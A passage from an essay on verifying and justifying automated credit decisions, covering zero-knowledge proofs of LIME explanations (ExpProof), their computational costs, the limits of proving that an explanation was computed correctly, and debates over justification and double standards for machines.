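The applicant would then have to trust the auditor, whose work she can't check either. That trust may be reasonable. Babic and colleagues note that doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They attribute trust in medicines largely to clinical trials and credible regulators. They also warn that institutions can abuse such trust, and an auditor that a bank chooses and pays would have a motive to do so.

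### Proving that an explanation came from the model

A bank may refuse to let outsiders run its model because it regards the model as a trade secret. Cryptographers have tried to solve this problem by letting the bank prove facts about the model without revealing it.

The first is a commitment, in which the bank puts its model's weights through a formula that produces a short string, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't find a second set of weights that would produce it, so the bank is tied to one model while keeping that model secret.

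The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) introduces the idea with the example of a citizen who could prove that she qualifies for an income-dependent benefit without disclosing her income.

To prove a calculation, the prover turns it into a large set of equations and shows that she knows hidden values that satisfy them all. The checker doesn't go through every equation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a common technique for proving a sum with $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number, and the prover must give an answer consistent with her earlier claims. A prover who started with a false total would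 almost certainly contradict herself.

Yadav and colleagues combined the two parts in a system called ExpProof, which proves that a lender computed a LIME explanation correctly.

1. The bank commits to its model's weights before it receives any applications. It also fixes the settings of the explanation method, such as how many altered copies of a file to use, and commits to a secret random number.
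2. The applicant sends her data with a random number of her own. The system combines the two numbers to generate the altered copies, so neither side can choose copies that favour it.
3. The bank runs the model on her file and on the copies, and fits LIME's linear model to the results.
4. The bank sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof, which her software checks against the published commitment.

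Fitting the linear model would be slow to prove step by step, so the bank proves only that the result is good enough. If $l(w)$ is the total error of the bank's line, including LIME's penalty for complexity, and $l(w^*)$ is the lowest total possible, a standard technique supplies a number $g$ that can't be higher than $l(w^*)$. It follows that

$$l(w)-l(w^*) \le l(w)-g$$

If the right-hand side is tiny, the bank's line must be almost the best one, and the proof doesn't have to cover how the bank found it.

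The researchers tested the system on three data sets, including the German Credit data, using small neural networks and forests of five or six decision trees. For the networks, each with two layers of 16 units, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. An average proof took 1.17 minutes, so a bank with 1,000 applications a day would need about 20 hours to generate the proofs one at a time on the researchers' 64-processor server. The researchers hadn't tried running several at once.

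They also tried a version of LIME for applicants far from the line between acceptance and refusal. If every altered copy of an applicant's file leads to a refusal, LIME has no differences to explain. This version first searches for a nearby file that the model would accept, then explains the decision there. By their measure, its explanations were at least as faithful to the model as those of standard LIME, but proving them took more computation.

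| What the proof covers | Model | Time to generate the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary LIME explanation | Small neural network | 1.2 minutes |
| One LIME explanation at the nearest border | Small neural network | 4.9 minutes |
| One run of a language model | GPT-2 | 22 seconds |
| One run of a language model on a long prompt | 13 billion weights | 13 minutes |

The last two figures come from earlier work that Xia and colleagues review, and the systems ran on different hardware, so the times aren't directly comparable. But they show why nobody can yet do for a large language model what ExpProof does for a small network. ExpProof used 300 altered copies of each file. If proving the run on each copy took 13 minutes and the runs couldn't share work, proving one explanation from the largest model in the table would take nearly three days.

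*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered zero-knowledge proofs of their models' outputs, and judged that proofs for the most advanced models would cost orders of magnitude too much for commercial use. This could change. Xia and colleagues list one company's claim to have proved the output of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, about 20 times the speed of the largest model in the table. But the claim comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer-reviewed.

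Checks that need less computation give weaker assurance. A secure chip can certify which program it ran, but then the customer has to trust the chip's maker. Several providers can run the same calculation and compare results, which works if at least one is honest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) instead seeks a scheme that catches providers who run a different model, with a small chance of missing one.

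### A valid proof of a misleading explanation

ExpProof would stop the bank from inventing an explanation or computing it from a different model. In symbols, if $f$ is the committed model, $x$ the applicant's file and $E$ the agreed explanation method, the proof establishes that the explanation $e$ satisfies

$$e = E(f,x)$$

Proving that an explanation was calculated correctly with $E$ doesn't establish that $E$ identifies real reasons. One version of SHAP gave retirement a share of about 0.38 in a refusal by a model that used only age. A bank could prove that it had calculated 0.38 correctly, but the explanation would still be wrong. It could also prove that a picture came from Guided Backpropagation, although that method produces much the same picture for an untrained network.

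The number of features reported also matters. In the experiments, ExpProof reported the five features with the largest weights. If the applicant's age came sixth out of 20, an honest bank would send her a valid proof of an explanation that didn't mention her age. Fixing the number in advance stops the bank from choosing it to suit her case, but the bank may have good reason to think that five will suit it across all its cases.

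Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system, ExpProof, deals only with whether someone can verify an explanation, and that explanations also have to be faithful, stable and resistant to attack. They add that a company could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations, and ExpProof would approve them because the company had computed them correctly from the model it committed to.

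A proof of training could prevent a developer from secretly adding a step that rewards innocent-looking explanations. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The developer proves that the model resulted from a declared training procedure on data it had committed to, without revealing the data or the model. But if the data consist of past decisions by loan officers who disliked lending to older people, a model trained exactly as declared will still learn to copy those decisions.

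A bank could make better use of the same cryptography by directly testing whether the applicant's age made the difference. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its training data and model, and an auditor can then request any calculation on them. The company returns the result with a proof that it did the calculation correctly. With this kind of system, the bank could prove what its model would have decided if the applicant had been 40, which takes two runs of the model instead of about 300.

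Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, criticise such systems more broadly. Building them requires turning a complicated governance problem into something a computer can verify, and Paris and colleagues argue that researchers often make fallacious assumptions in doing so. Dishonest companies can exploit the resulting loopholes, while the public trusts them more because they have passed a check. Paris and colleagues want a more interdisciplinary approach that includes non-technical forms of verification.

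This is a reasonable worry about ExpProof, even though its designers state its limits clearly. The applicant might receive a letter with "explanation cryptographically verified" printed above "short credit history". She would probably think the bank had proved why it refused her, when it had proved only that it ran LIME properly. The criticism applies less to a proof of what the model would have decided if she were 40, because that is close to what she wants to know. But such a proof still wouldn't show whether the model used stand-ins for age or whether an officer overruled it.

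### Is a good reason enough?

Babic and colleagues argue that people should ask for a justification of an automated decision instead of an explanation. They think people can trust a model without understanding it if the model is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. They apply this argument to hiring, social care and loans as well as medicine.

Their main comparison is with appeals in US courts. An appeals judge normally considers whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound, not what actually led the trial judge to the decision, which even the trial judge may not know. They also argue that an explanation often fails to address the real dispute. Suppose a hospital's model puts Tom low in the queue for a kidney. Knowing how the model calculated his position won't tell him whether it was fair. To address that, someone has to defend how the hospital weighs need, chances of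 survival and equal treatment.

This is convincing about Tom, but the loan example is harder. The 67-year-old's short credit history may justify refusing her, and the bank could say so even though its real reason was her age.

Babic and colleagues would also examine the process and the pattern of results, which is a partial answer. In another version of their flu example, doctors who aim to treat the sickest turn away black patients four times as often as white ones. Their justification may hold if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not if the doctors are failing to recognise illness in black patients. Examining the bank in the same way would show that it lends to younger people with short credit histories, so its justification would fail. But the examiner would still need evidence about how the bank decides, either from other applicants' files or from access to the model.

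Even a justification that fits the bank's whole pattern of decisions can mislead her about the future. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with a short credit history and, separately, everyone over 65. It would have refused her at 40 too, so citing her short credit history is consistent with how it treats younger people. But if she builds up her credit history in response, the bank will refuse her again at 70 because of her age.

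Two of their own examples suggest that real reasons sometimes matter. One, meant to show that understanding doesn't guarantee trust, is a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that makes a fair result less likely for anyone who drives a red sports car. People would rightly distrust it, but only because they could see the rule about cars. If the system were a black box, the hospital might be able to defend each low ranking by pointing to something in the patient's medical record.

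Babic and colleagues also accept, in a footnote, that an appeals court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, and they call this an extreme exception. But a bribe matters even if the judge's written opinion is excellent, and a lender's unlawful use of age seems to matter for the same reason. The law excludes certain influences on a decision however well someone can defend the result. Babic and colleagues themselves say that people may want to keep race or religion out of a decision whatever the consequences. A good argument for the result can't show that a model has kept such influences out.

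The applicant therefore needs to know whether a forbidden factor affected the decision, but she doesn't need a full explanation of the model. An auditor can investigate this without being able to explain how the model works.

Babic and colleagues also recognise that organisations can give false justifications, or use them to placate people. They still think a duty to justify decisions would limit power, because it makes the decision-maker say something others can challenge. This is true if somebody is in a position to challenge it. They add that a justification can show respect for the person affected, though one that conceals the use of her age would show disrespect.

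Afroogh and colleagues would also move away from explanation, but they would have experts test and certify how well a system performs. In lending, good performance wouldn't be enough, because a model might predict repayment accurately partly by using age.

### Do machines face a stricter standard than people?

If people often don't know their own reasons, it may seem unfair to demand more from a machine. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that much of the demand for transparent algorithms rests on this double standard. People usually accept explanations that cite each other's beliefs and aims, without asking what happened in anyone's brain. Zerilli and colleagues thought algorithms should be held to a comparable standard, without having to reveal all their inner workings.

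Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in defence of a double standard, arguing that in some situations people should expect more transparency from an algorithm than from a person. They discussed automated transport as one area where this matters.

Babic and colleagues argue that people mistakenly ask for a machine's motives because they are used to asking for each other's, although machines have no motives to disclose. They also cite research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues on people's illusion that they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. If that research is right, the standard for human explanations may seem easier to meet only because listeners overestimate how much they learn from those explanations.

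Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be odd to demand a full account of a model's calculations, and few applicants could use one. But treating people and machines alike doesn't mean accepting the same evidence from both. The applicant can fairly ask either a loan officer or a model's operator whether the answer would have been different if she had been 40. The officer can only give an opinion, while the operator can rerun the model with the age changed and find out. It isn't unfair to expect the operator to do so, since the test takes little effort and the model may apply the same rule to thousands of other people.

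When a bank replaces an officer with a model, it removes some checks that work only on people, such as questioning under oath, so it should have to offer the checks that the model makes possible.

### Which remedy catches which fault?

A remedy that corrects a sincere mistake may not work against a lie, and some remedies can show that a stated reason is false but not whether anyone meant to deceive.

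| Remedy | Lie | Sincere error | Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Exposes a false reason if the bank really used that model | Prevents most mistakes about what the model did | Makes one unnecessary if the model is short |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Makes it harder to invent a criterion later | Reduces unconscious shifts in criteria | Little effect |
| Record made during the decision | Prevents later changes, but not a false entry | Corrects bad memory, but not an influence nobody noticed | Preserves details missing from the letter |
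| Paired tests and pooled cases | Can disprove the stated reason, but rarely show intent | Can disprove the stated reason | Can show that a missing factor mattered |
| Auditor access to the model | Can disprove a false claim about the model | Can disprove a false claim about the model | Can show whether the letter left out a deciding factor |
| Cryptographic proof of an explanation | Prevents an invented result, but not the choice of a misleading method | Prevents mistakes in running the method, but not faults in the method | Leaves it unchanged |
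| Justification without the real reason | Doesn't expose it unless the pattern of decisions contradicts the justification | Doesn't expose it unless the pattern of decisions contradicts the justification | Makes a full explanation unnecessary, but can hide a forbidden factor |
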